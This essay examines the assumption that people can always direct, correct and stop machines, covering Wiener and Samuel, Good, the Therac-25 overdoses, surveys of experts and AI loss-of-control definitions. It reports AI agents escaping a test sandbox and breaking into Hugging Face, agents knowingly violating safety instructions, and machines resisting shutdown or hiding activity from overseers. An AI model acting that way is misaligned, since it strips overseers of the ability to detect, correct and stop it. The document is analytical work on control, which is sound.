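# The assumption in technology design that machines will always submit to human control

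## What the assumption says and who holds it

Technology designers commonly assume that they or their users will be able to direct a machine, correct it when it goes wrong and switch it off. The assumption is so ordinary that designers seldom write it down. An escalator has a red stop button, a bank can suspend its payment system, and a householder can turn the boiler off at the wall. The assumption is now disputed in artificial intelligence, because engineers build systems that act for hours without anyone approving each step. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already criticized the popular belief in 1960 that a man-made machine must stay subject to man and open to his interference at any time.

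The assumption is that people will always be able to direct, correct and shut down the machines they build. The word "always" matters most, since nobody doubts that people can usually stop most machines. "People" here means those with legitimate authority over a machine. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on rival meanings of controlling technology, describes a teenage girl whose old laptop has been taken over by intruders. The laptop still responds to commands, but not to hers. Those with legitimate authority may be a machine's makers, operators or users, and these groups rarely have the same controls.

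### The four parts of the premise

The premise bundles together four claims, and much confusion comes from arguing about one of them as if it were the whole.

- Foreseeability: the machine does only what its makers instructed and could foresee. A passenger presses 4 and the lift goes to the fourth floor, because an engineer wrote that rule and tested it.
- Timely detection: a person notices that intervention is needed while it can still help. A bank clerk spots a duplicated batch of payments before the money leaves the bank.
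- Effective intervention: the override, stop command or power cut works when someone uses it. A shopper hits the red button and the escalator stops.
- Non-resistance: the machine does not act to prevent or undo the intervention. A boiler that a plumber has switched off stays off.

Having one of these does not guarantee having another. Suppose the network drops a confirmation, so a payment system sends the payment again and the customer pays twice. Nobody foresaw this, but a clerk notices it, suspends the system and reverses the charge, so only foreseeability has failed. Or suppose the system follows its makers' instructions and keeps paying a supplier whose contract has ended, until an auditor checks the books a year later. A stop command would have worked at any time that year, but nobody knew to give it.

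Intervention can also be the only part of control that fails. For example, an operator may suspend a system and the main server may stop, while a second server that never received the order keeps working through the queue. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion piece about military systems, has this fault in its central example. The screen confirms that a logistics system has stopped redirecting shipments, but a separate process keeps issuing changes until it is too late to cancel them.

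An everyday example of failing non-resistance is a supervisor program, which many computer systems run to restart any service that crashes. When an operator shuts down a payment service, the supervisor starts it again seconds later. The supervisor has no wish to survive, but it still undoes the shutdown until the operator stops the supervisor too. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism. The objection is fair, but the definition of non-resistance doesn't mention motive, so a machine can fail it whether or not the word fits.

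The parts affect one another in practice. Successful resistance is also a failure of effective intervention, and software that conceals its activity defeats timely detection. Foreseeability is special because people who are sure of it tend to stop worrying about the rest. If a machine can do only what its makers put into it, ways to detect and stop unexpected behavior seem not worth paying for. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* accepts the point, which it credits to Ada Lovelace, that programs are incapable of genuine novelty. It then observes that a gap always remains between what a person can specify about a program in advance and what the program does when it runs. A program that contains only its makers' instructions can therefore still surprise them.

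Human control also depends on detecting a problem in time. The Eurasia Review piece divides any human response into four steps: noticing the problem, deciding what to do, delivering the intervention and confirming its effect. If these steps take longer than the time left before serious harm, even a working stop button will not prevent it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on AI regulation, gives a similar reason why people could not simply unplug a dangerous system. They may realise their mistake too late, particularly if the system has hidden what it is doing, although the paper also allows that they may manage to disable it.

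### Language models, agents and sandboxes

Most of the current argument concerns language models, which are programs that produce text. Developers train a model by feeding it an enormous quantity of writing and adjusting billions of numerical settings until it continues text well. They do not write rules for its answers, as a lift engineer writes rules for which floor the lift goes to. They discover much of what the model will do by trying it, so its behaviour is harder to foresee from the start.

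A chatbot is a language model that answers a person's questions. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, files or networks so that it can act over many steps without a person approving each one. The model receives a goal and a description of the tools it may use, then produces text that a surrounding program treats as a command. The program carries out the command and returns the result to the model, which produces the next command. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* lists email, web browsing, writing code and operating other software among the tasks agents do this way. Somebody has to act on a chatbot's error before it changes anything outside the conversation, but an agent may alter a file or send a message in error and then go on to the next step.

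Engineers usually test agents in a sandbox, an environment cut off from real systems so that mistakes stay inside. Because people set this limit beforehand, it is useful where events move too fast for a person to intervene. But sandboxes have faults too, and in July 2026 agents being tested at OpenAI got out of theirs and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The Indian Express distinguishes two approaches to controlling AI systems. Alignment work tries to make the model reliably pursue the objectives its developers intended, which mainly concerns foreseeability and non-resistance. Work on external control and security focuses on the model's surroundings, and so on detection and intervention. Neither can fully replace the other. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that people must be able to see a loss of control to contain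 it, and that their ability to detect one has not kept pace with what agents can do.

### Absolute and high confidence

Designers who accept the assumption may still build very different machines, depending on how confident they are in it. A designer who is certain that control cannot fail makes no provision for failure, while one who thinks failure is unlikely provides for it anyway.

Treating a failure as impossible and giving it a probability of, say, one in a million seem like similar beliefs, but they lead to very different engineering decisions. Roughly speaking, a safeguard is worth building when the probability of the failure, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the cost of the safeguard. If the probability is zero, every safeguard is a waste of money, however terrible the harm. If the probability is one in a million per journey and a lift makes 200,000 journeys a year, the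 owner should expect a failure about once in five years.

Lift makers have high confidence in their machines but still plan for failure. The ropes that hold the cabin very rarely break, yet makers fit a governor that trips when the cabin falls too fast, and clamps that then grip the guide rails. They also fit interlocks, which are devices that physically or logically block a dangerous state whatever the main controller commands. In a lift, an interlock keeps the motor from running while a landing door is open. None of this equipment depends on the controller being right. Designers who plan for failure must also decide what the safe state is, meaning a condition in which people can leave the system without it causing harm. For a lift in a burning building, the safe state is a cabin at an exit floor with its doors open, so switching the cabin off between floors does not make it safe.

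The two attitudes also differ when evidence is missing, for example when an automated system's logs have a gap. Somebody with absolute confidence has no reason to act, since nothing shows that anything is wrong. In any high-stakes operation, the Eurasia Review piece would instead require the organisation to show that it can still enforce its limits, and would cut the system's permissions in proportion to the uncertainty.

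It is not settled how far the lift-maker's approach applies to AI. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the engineer Qinghua Lu, a panel member, makes the case in favour. She points out that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, but warns that these practices may not be enough for more capable agents. Two safeguards that each fail once in a thousand times will fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. Unlike a frayed lift rope, an agent can try one route after another towards a goal and may well find the gap in both safeguards, so their failures may not be independent. The panel accordingly leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand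 them and plan around them.

### Loss of control

In its first thematic brief, from September 2026, the same panel says that people have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. This is the definition of loss of control that governments are now most likely to encounter. The UN General Assembly established the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity.

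Because the definition includes the word "reliably", people have lost control once they can no longer count on stopping the system, even if it is doing no harm. They can also suffer a serious accident without losing control. The machine does not have to intend anything. The definition covers directing, constraining and stopping a system but does not mention detection, which it has to presuppose because people cannot reliably stop something they have not noticed.

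Others define loss of control more loosely or more narrowly. In November 2026 the Hindustan Times described loss-of-control incidents as actions outside a system's intended rules, goals or oversight that make it difficult for operators to stop, steer or reverse it. It also reported a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation, of 11.3 such incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026. A count that high suggests a low threshold for what qualifies. The Eurasia Review piece uses a narrower definition, under which control has failed when accountable people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside the system's authorised scope in the time the mission requires. By that definition, if an agent oversteps its permissions and its operators stop it within the hour, it has committed a violation but they have not lost control of it.

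*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The panel refuses to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Sceptics can find some support in its account of the 2026 break-in, where the default interpretation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel's graver concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and knowingly violate safety instructions.

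### Who holds the premise

Hardly anyone explicitly endorses the assumption, so evidence about who holds it has to come from surveys. The most direct evidence is a small survey by Severin Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability someone assigns to a catastrophe caused by AI.) Field based the statements on the most common objections to AI safety work in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers. He emailed the survey to 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and added a group of safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship where he was working.

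Thirty-five per cent agreed with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly," which comes close to the assumption. The table shows the answers to it and to three related statements.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
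| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The overall mean for the off-switch statement was 2.76, slightly towards disagreement, and answers varied more than for any of the other eight statements. The statement covers timely detection, effective intervention and non-resistance, but not foreseeability. The word "always" makes it a test of absolute confidence. A lift engineer who thinks brakes nearly always work ought to disagree with the equivalent statement about lifts, so the 65 per cent who did not agree may include many people who are quite relaxed about AI.

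Field found that beliefs fell into two clusters. People in the "controllable tool" cluster tended to think that AIs can always be turned off, that future AIs will have no goals of their own, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They also tended to want advanced AI sooner. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expected AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People who knew the safety literature were more likely to hold the second set of beliefs. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than humans, 15 per cent agreed that AIs can always be turned off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

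Field takes this to suggest that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The data do not establish that, because they are correlations, and people who already worry about AI are the most likely to read about supervising it. The survey also included a small experiment in which respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or technology. Their opinions barely changed, which gives Field's interpretation little support, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

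The sample is also limited. The response rate was about 10 per cent, only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the final third of the questionnaire, and Field, the sole author, acknowledges that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Safety researchers made up 9.3 per cent of respondents, or about ten people at most. Every answer is a whole number, so a group that small could have a mean of 1.29 only if seven people answered. If one of them had chosen "strongly agree" instead of "strongly disagree", the mean would have been 1.86. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else would probably remain, but the exact figure is not very reliable.

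No newer survey appears to have put the same question to AI experts. In the closest one, *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) questioned 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. They asked whether operators could detect an agent exceeding its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour. Forty-eight per cent answered that it depends entirely on implementation, and 26 per cent thought it difficult or impossible. The median respondent put the probability of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33 per cent, though the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent.

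A person can doubt that machines will always submit to human control without expecting catastrophe. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that University College London polled 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3 per cent of them named out-of-control AI that threatens human existence as their greatest worry. The pollsters got that figure by reading written reflections and sorting them by theme. It counts only each researcher's greatest worry, so it would leave out someone who doubts that an off switch will always work but worries more about disinformation. The poll also predates the spread of AI agents. In July 2026, Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the UN panel, expressed the doubt in more modest terms. The National's *UN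 warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) quotes her as telling reporters that no expert can promise the most advanced systems will do as people instruct them.

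## The 1960 dispute between Wiener and Samuel

In 1960 two American researchers disagreed in the journal *Science* about whether people could lose control of machines that learn. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Arthur Samuel worked at IBM, where he had written a program that learned to play checkers. Wiener cited such programs as evidence that machines could escape their makers' control. Samuel replied that a machine only carries out its programmer's intentions.

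### Lovelace, Butler and Turing

Both views were older than the electronic computer. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that he never finished. Ada Lovelace published a translation of a French account of it in 1843 and added her *Notes by the Translator*. In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints, she warned against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it could not originate anything, but "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

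Later writers have repeated Lovelace's remark to play down claims about computers, and *No Ghost in the Machine*, in The American Scholar, uses part of it to head an argument that computers cannot think. But Lovelace was describing a limit on what the engine could do, not promising that somebody could always stop it, and a machine that originates nothing may still carry out a mistaken order before anyone can cancel it.

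The English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to dominate people. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), the inhabitants of an imaginary country have destroyed most of their machines to prevent this. Butler was writing about machines such as steam engines, which had power but could not process information.

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing applied Butler's prediction to thinking machines. His talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* proposed that a schoolmaster without detailed knowledge of a machine's inner workings should teach it, using one key for pleasure and another for pain. A mechanic could return the machine to an earlier state if he suspected a fault. Turing thought such machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that we should expect them to take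 control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. He did not explain how they would do so, or what would prevent the mechanic from resetting them.

### Wiener's argument

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) tried to explain how control could fail. He rejected the belief, which he attributed to the man in the street, that machines have no originality and so nothing can come out of them that people have not put in. He also rejected the inference many people drew from it, that a man-made machine "must remain continually subject to man", so that they could interfere with it or change its policy at any time.

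The belief combines two claims, that machines cannot be original and that humans can always control them, and the second doesn't follow from the first. A lorry rolling downhill without brakes has no originality, but its driver still cannot stop it. Wiener attacked both claims, using different examples for each.

Samuel used checkers to argue against Wiener's claim about originality. No computer could examine every line of play. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a Fortune article for which Samuel was a main source, reports that a game offers about 10⁴⁰ choices. Samuel's program therefore looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. Wiener described this kind of scoring in *God and Golem, Inc*, a short book he finished in 1963. The program gives points for command of the board, mobility and pieces, and multiplies each by a weight.

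Suppose the program gives command a weight of 10, mobility 3 and pieces 2. A move that gains one point of command scores 10, while a move that gains one point of mobility and two pieces scores 3 + 4 = 7, so the program plays the first. Between games it calculates from its record which weights would have favoured the positions that led to wins. If it changes the weights to 9, 4 and 4, the same moves score 9 and 12, and it plays the second. The programmer wrote the rule for changing the weights, but he did not choose the new weights or the new move.

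Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs were markedly better at checkers than their programmers. He concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. That conclusion is too strong, because Samuel could lose every game and still stop the computer, alter the weights or delete the program. The example is evidence against foreseeability, but not against the other three parts of the assumption.

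Wiener used the speed of machines to explain how surprise could lead to loss of control. He conceded that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they could build. But they may not understand it until long after it has finished its task, too late for their criticism to be useful. He compared them to a driver who reacts so slowly that the car hits the wall first.

He also pointed out that the power to act is useless without the information needed to use it. In locomotor ataxia, a disorder of the nervous system, a patient with sound muscles may be unable to stand because he cannot feel the position of his body. Similarly, the people in charge of a fast machine may have a working switch but not know, "until too late, when to turn it off".

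Wiener's best-known example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The example illustrates speed poorly, since six months is plenty of time to notice a warehouse filling up. It is a better example of a badly chosen goal. Without showing any originality, the factory does what the owner asked for instead of what he wanted.

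Wiener thought the same mistake could be fatal in war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning those games did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country's survival. He argued that when a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for people to intervene, they must be quite sure that its purpose is the one they desire and not "a colorful imitation of it".

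Wiener also argued from an analogy with slavery. Masters wanted obedient slaves who were intelligent enough to be useful, but he wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions rather than obeyed his wishes.

I think most readers would find this the weakest of Wiener's arguments, because the Greek had his own interests and good reason to pursue them, and Wiener did not show that this would be true of a machine.

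The analogy also fits poorly with the bottle factory, where the trouble comes from obeying too literally. But a version of the analogy works without assuming any motive. If the Greek's advice was better than the Roman could judge, the Roman would come to approve whatever the Greek proposed, and would keep his authority without really using it.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960 that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He defended the belief, which Wiener had attributed to the man in the street, that nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in, barring an occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary intentions that follow from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who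 disagreed had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

The phrase "subsidiary intentions" makes Samuel's claim more careful than Lovelace's remark. A checkers program may play as if it wanted to hold the centre of the board, although nobody gave it that aim for that game. Samuel could say that the aim follows from the instruction to win and the rules for learning, without claiming that he foresaw each move. He regularly played against the program and knew he had not.

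Samuel kept to this position. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later he told *Fortune* that his program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, not through any technique unknown to people. These advantages let it complete in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Burck reports that Samuel expected machines to modify their own rules, program other machines and even design more powerful ones. But Samuel thought people would stay in control, because someone would have to show the machines how to do each of these things, which would require a still greater understanding.

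In March 1981 Samuel returned to the subject in comments for P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh. Samuel (1981) praised an earlier, calmer paper by Wiener but called Wiener's later concern with automation an "almost paranoid obsession". He wrote that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers would do a great deal of good. In what looks like an earlier draft, Samuel accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

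Two decades without a disaster of the kind Wiener feared is some evidence for Samuel. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most computers in those decades ran fixed programs for jobs such as record-keeping, and Wiener's argument was mainly about machines that learn. Wiener also never claimed that computers would be useless, so the fact that they had done much good was consistent with his argument.

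### Intentions, speed and foresight

Samuel's claim about intentions does not answer Wiener's claim about speed. Even if every aim in a machine comes from its programmer, the machine can act on a mistaken aim before anyone notices. The bottle factory carries out only its owner's intention, yet the owner goes bankrupt. Wiener's premise also follows from Samuel's explanation of his own defeats. If a program does in seconds an analysis that would take a person years, nobody can check the analysis before the program acts on it.

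The claim also does not establish foresight. Wiener granted in his 1963 book that the designer had, in one sense, built in all of the program's unexpected intelligence. But he argued that the designer need not have foreseen the program's new habits, because a designer who had foreseen them would have beaten it easily. The inference isn't quite valid, because a person can know exactly how a pocket calculator works and still lose to it at long division. Samuel's defeats do show that knowing a method is different from knowing its results, and a person deciding whether to intervene needs to know the results.

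Accounts differ on whether Samuel could beat the program. Wiener wrote that Samuel, who was no expert at checkers, could beat it again after some instruction and practice, whereas Burck reported in October 1964 that it consistently beat him. The program may have improved in the meantime. The result has little bearing on the question of human control, since Samuel could switch off the computer whether or not he won.

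Samuel's reply is stronger against the analogy with slavery. If a machine wants nothing, it has no reason to deceive its master or object to being turned off. But Samuel accepts that a machine can derive subsidiary intentions from the ones it is given, and this causes a difficulty. A machine meant to finish a task might, by following its rules, adopt the subsidiary aim of preventing interruptions, because an interrupted task stays unfinished. It would then resist being turned off without having a will of its own. Later mathematical work on shutdown examines whether a designer can remove that incentive.

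A defender of Samuel could say that none of this makes control impossible. The owner of the bottle factory can set a limit beforehand, so that production stops when the warehouse is full. The limit will work however fast the machine runs, even if he doesn't understand its strategy. A designer can also make a machine wait for approval before any irreversible step. This is a good answer to Wiener where people can list the dangerous outcomes in advance, but a machine that waits for people loses much of the speed they bought it for.

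David Johnson of the University of Washington and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist, also raised this worry about speed in the 1960s. They warned that military computers would react too quickly for the people nominally in charge to make decisions. Burck thought they had assumed the worst of people, and that the existence of such warnings showed people were unlikely to ignore them. He added that military and computer experts were already studying the problem. That is a reason to expect some precautions, but not to assume they will be sufficient.

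Wiener and Samuel were closer on blame than their exchange suggests. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview from February 1964, Wiener said the danger was essentially intellectual laziness. He said the idea of thinking robots taking over the earth was science fiction, unless people decided to leave everything to the machine. If people ended up less intelligent than their machines, he said, the result would be suicide, not assassination. Samuel also blamed people for the harm computers did. But he found this reassuring and Wiener did not, since people who cause a failure may still be unable to stop it.

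### Programmed and trained systems

Samuel decided what his program should look for on the board, and training adjusted how much each feature mattered. The developers of a language model decide much less, since nobody has assigned a meaning to the settings that training adjusts.

Everything that comes out of a system trained on text still results from what people put in, since they chose the text and wrote the training procedure. But "what people put in" now covers so much that it no longer helps anyone predict the output, so people still have to test the system to see what it produces.

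Samuel's claim about intentions is harder to defend when a machine is trained. Suppose a company wants to help its customers quickly, and trains a support system by rewarding short conversations. The system may learn to end conversations with anyone whose problem is difficult. Nobody at the company intended this, and nobody could have predicted it by reading the program. Samuel could reply that the behaviour follows from a measure the company chose, and sceptics make much the same argument about the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. This is a fair point about responsibility, but it does not make such behaviour easier to foresee.

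Samuel did acknowledge, according to Burck, that people might one day build a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of them. Researchers were already experimenting with circuits that strengthened their own connections after successful responses, such as the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had built to recognise letters and numbers. But Samuel thought making a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. He argued that too little was known about the brain's wiring, and that people's ability to control a mechanical brain would grow with their understanding of it.

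Fortune added that a copy would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. That figure seems wrong. The article's own numbers, 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, give a total of about $10.5 billion, roughly a hundred-millionth of the published figure, so cost was a much smaller obstacle than readers would have supposed.

Samuel's guess about copying the brain may have been right, since engineers have not done it. But they have built very large networks of adjustable connections and made them capable without first understanding how they work. Samuel had relied on that understanding coming first. Developers now work more like Turing's schoolmaster, who teaches a machine without knowing what happens inside it.

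Training strengthens Wiener's case about foresight, and even his concession that people will understand their machines sooner or later now looks a little optimistic. His comparison with magic that grants wishes literally is less apt today. He retold "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. A language model, trained on human writing, can often infer what a person means by a badly worded request. Asked to maximise the output of a bottle factory, it might well ask how many bottles the owner can sell. However, a model can infer what somebody wants without acting on it, so the problem of the wrong purpose remains.

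Trained systems are also easier to correct in one respect, because developers can save copies of a model during training and go back to an earlier one, much as Turing allowed his mechanic to do. But restoring the model does not recover money an agent has already sent or withdraw a file it has already published.

### Good's condition

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Samuel had also expected machines to design machines, but he thought that people would have to understand more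 at every step, whereas in Good's account the machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thus treated a machine's submission, which Wiener's man in the street had taken for granted, as a condition that might not hold. The condition is also partly circular, because people could trust the machine's advice on controlling it only if it were already docile.

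## The Therac-25 radiation machine

Wiener's warnings were mainly about machines that learn. The Therac-25, which treated cancer with radiation, ran a fixed program, so its behavior should have been much easier to predict. But it gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Its manufacturer, the state corporation Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed eleven of the machines, five in the United States and six in Canada.

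No government held a formal inquiry into the accidents. Leveson and Turner (1993) compiled the fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, from lawsuits, regulators' files and letters. They could not get detailed information about how AECL developed and managed its software, so they had to infer much of this.

### Electrons, X-rays and the turntable

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a beam to destroy tumours. The electron beam could treat tissue near the surface of the body directly. To reach deeper tissue, the machine fired the electrons at a target, which gave off X-rays. A hospital could therefore buy one machine for both kinds of treatment.

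Electron and X-ray treatments needed very different beams. In electron mode, magnets spread a fairly weak beam until it was safe for the patient. In X-ray mode, the beam current was about 100 times greater, because the X-rays had to pass through a cone-shaped filter that evened them out and absorbed most of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into the path of the beam, with the magnets at one position and the target and filter at another. A third position, where nobody expected a beam, held a mirror that let the operator use ordinary light to see where the beam would fall.

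The strong beam is dangerous when the turntable is anywhere except the X-ray position. The target and filter are then out of the beam's path, and the patient receives a current meant to be used with them in place.

AECL had built an earlier machine, the Therac-20, with the French company CGR. They based it on a CGR model that hospitals had used without a computer, and added one only for convenience. The Therac-20 kept independent circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam, along with mechanical interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer from the start and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. Software turned the turntable, read its position from three small switches and controlled whether the beam could come on. One person wrote the program over several years, reusing parts of the earlier machines' code.

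Leveson and Turner observe that relying on software instead of hardware interlocks was becoming common, as companies decided that the interlocks were not worth the expense or trusted software more. The choice had some merit, since programs don't wear out as switches do, and in normal use a computer can check more things than a set of relays. But on the Therac-25 a single program error could now both create the dangerous combination and let it through.

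### Two faults in the program

The first fault depended on how fast the operator typed. Most patients were having X-rays, so an operator could easily type "x" when she meant "e" for electrons. She would then move the cursor up, correct the letter and press the return key to move through the remaining fields. If she did this within about eight seconds, the program malfunctioned.

1. The operator typed "x" and reached the bottom line of the screen, and the program recorded that she had finished entering data.
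2. One routine set the beam for X-rays and then began to adjust a series of bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator went back up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom line.
4. The routine looked for such changes only while a certain marker was on, and the program switched the marker off after the first magnet. The routine therefore missed the correction.
5. A separate routine did read the correction, and it moved the turntable to the electron position.
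6. The program never compared the beam with the turntable. The screen displayed "beam ready", and the operator turned the beam on.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of several simultaneous processes finishes first. This one occurred only when the operator typed quickly.

The second fault was in a counter. While the operator was preparing a patient, the program ran a set-up test several hundred times, adding 1 to the counter on each pass. Another routine checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter was stored in one byte, which can hold only numbers from 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 returned it to 0, and the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. If the operator gave the "set" command at that moment, the beam could come on at full energy with the mirror still in its path. AECL later corrected this by giving the counter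 the same non-zero value on every pass.

Samuel could rightly have said that the computer carried out its instructions in both cases. A careful enough reader of the program could also have predicted both faults, which isn't possible by reading the billions of settings in a language model. But nobody at AECL had predicted the Therac-25's faults, and the physicists and operators who might have intervened had never seen the code.

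### The six overdoses

Hospitals at the time measured radiation doses in rads. A typical single treatment was about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it. The doses in the table are rough estimates because the faults delivered very different amounts on different machines.

| Date and place | Estimated dose (rads) | Harm to the patient | AECL's first response |
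|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
| 26 July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of her cancer in November | Blamed a faulty switch |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Skin ulcer, scarring and minor disability | Replied that the machine could not have caused the injury |
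| 21 March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died five months later | Said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical fault |
| 11 April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 | Brain injury; died three weeks later | Reproduced the fault once the hospital's physicist had explained how |
| 17 January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April, having already been terminally ill | Investigated and found the counter fault |

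The typing fault explains the two overdoses in Tyler, and the counter fault explains the second one in Yakima. Nobody has established the cause of the first three, although an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought the counter fault probably caused the one in Hamilton too.

In the first accident in Tyler, the operator had little information about what was happening. The patient lay in a shielded room, and that day the intercom was broken and the video monitor unplugged. The machine stopped almost at once and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units, out of the 202 she had requested. A sheet attached to the machine explained the code only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did when the machine paused. The beam struck the patient again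 as he was getting up to find help, and he went to the door and pounded on it.

The reading was low because the beam was more intense than the ion chambers, the instruments that measured the dose, could register. The operator therefore had no timely warning of the overdose, and the low reading on the display gave them a reason to deliver more radiation.

In Tyler, a working stop button could not have prevented the first burn, because the overdose took less than a second. The machine's automatic cut-off worked, but it needed three high readings in a row and took about 0.3 seconds. The operator then restarted the machine, as she had learned to do. People who worry about control usually imagine a different failure, in which a machine undoes a human command to stop.

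AECL's engineers spent a day in Tyler without reproducing the malfunction. After an outside firm ruled out an electrical fault, the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator was treating another man when the same message appeared. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. He needed practice before he could type fast enough. An AECL engineer who tried the procedure at normal speed reported that he could not reproduce the error.

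### Where the confidence came from

AECL had analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it and assigns each a probability. The analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It did include computer hardware failures, and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either number. If the first figure is a rate per hour, AECL expected that failure about once in 11 million years.

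AECL could not have done enough testing to support such a number. Its quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if no dangerous error occurred in that time, this would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that such errors occur less than about once in 900 hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, still find it necessary to state that testing alone is insufficient.

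AECL's safety figures also discouraged investigation. After the Hamilton accident, the company could not reproduce the switch failure it suspected and told the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. It still modified the switches and wrote to hospitals that the machine was now at least five orders of magnitude (100,000 times) safer. When a patient in Yakima developed a striped burn three months later, the staff did not believe that such a machine could have malfunctioned. They x-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, but the patterns were different.

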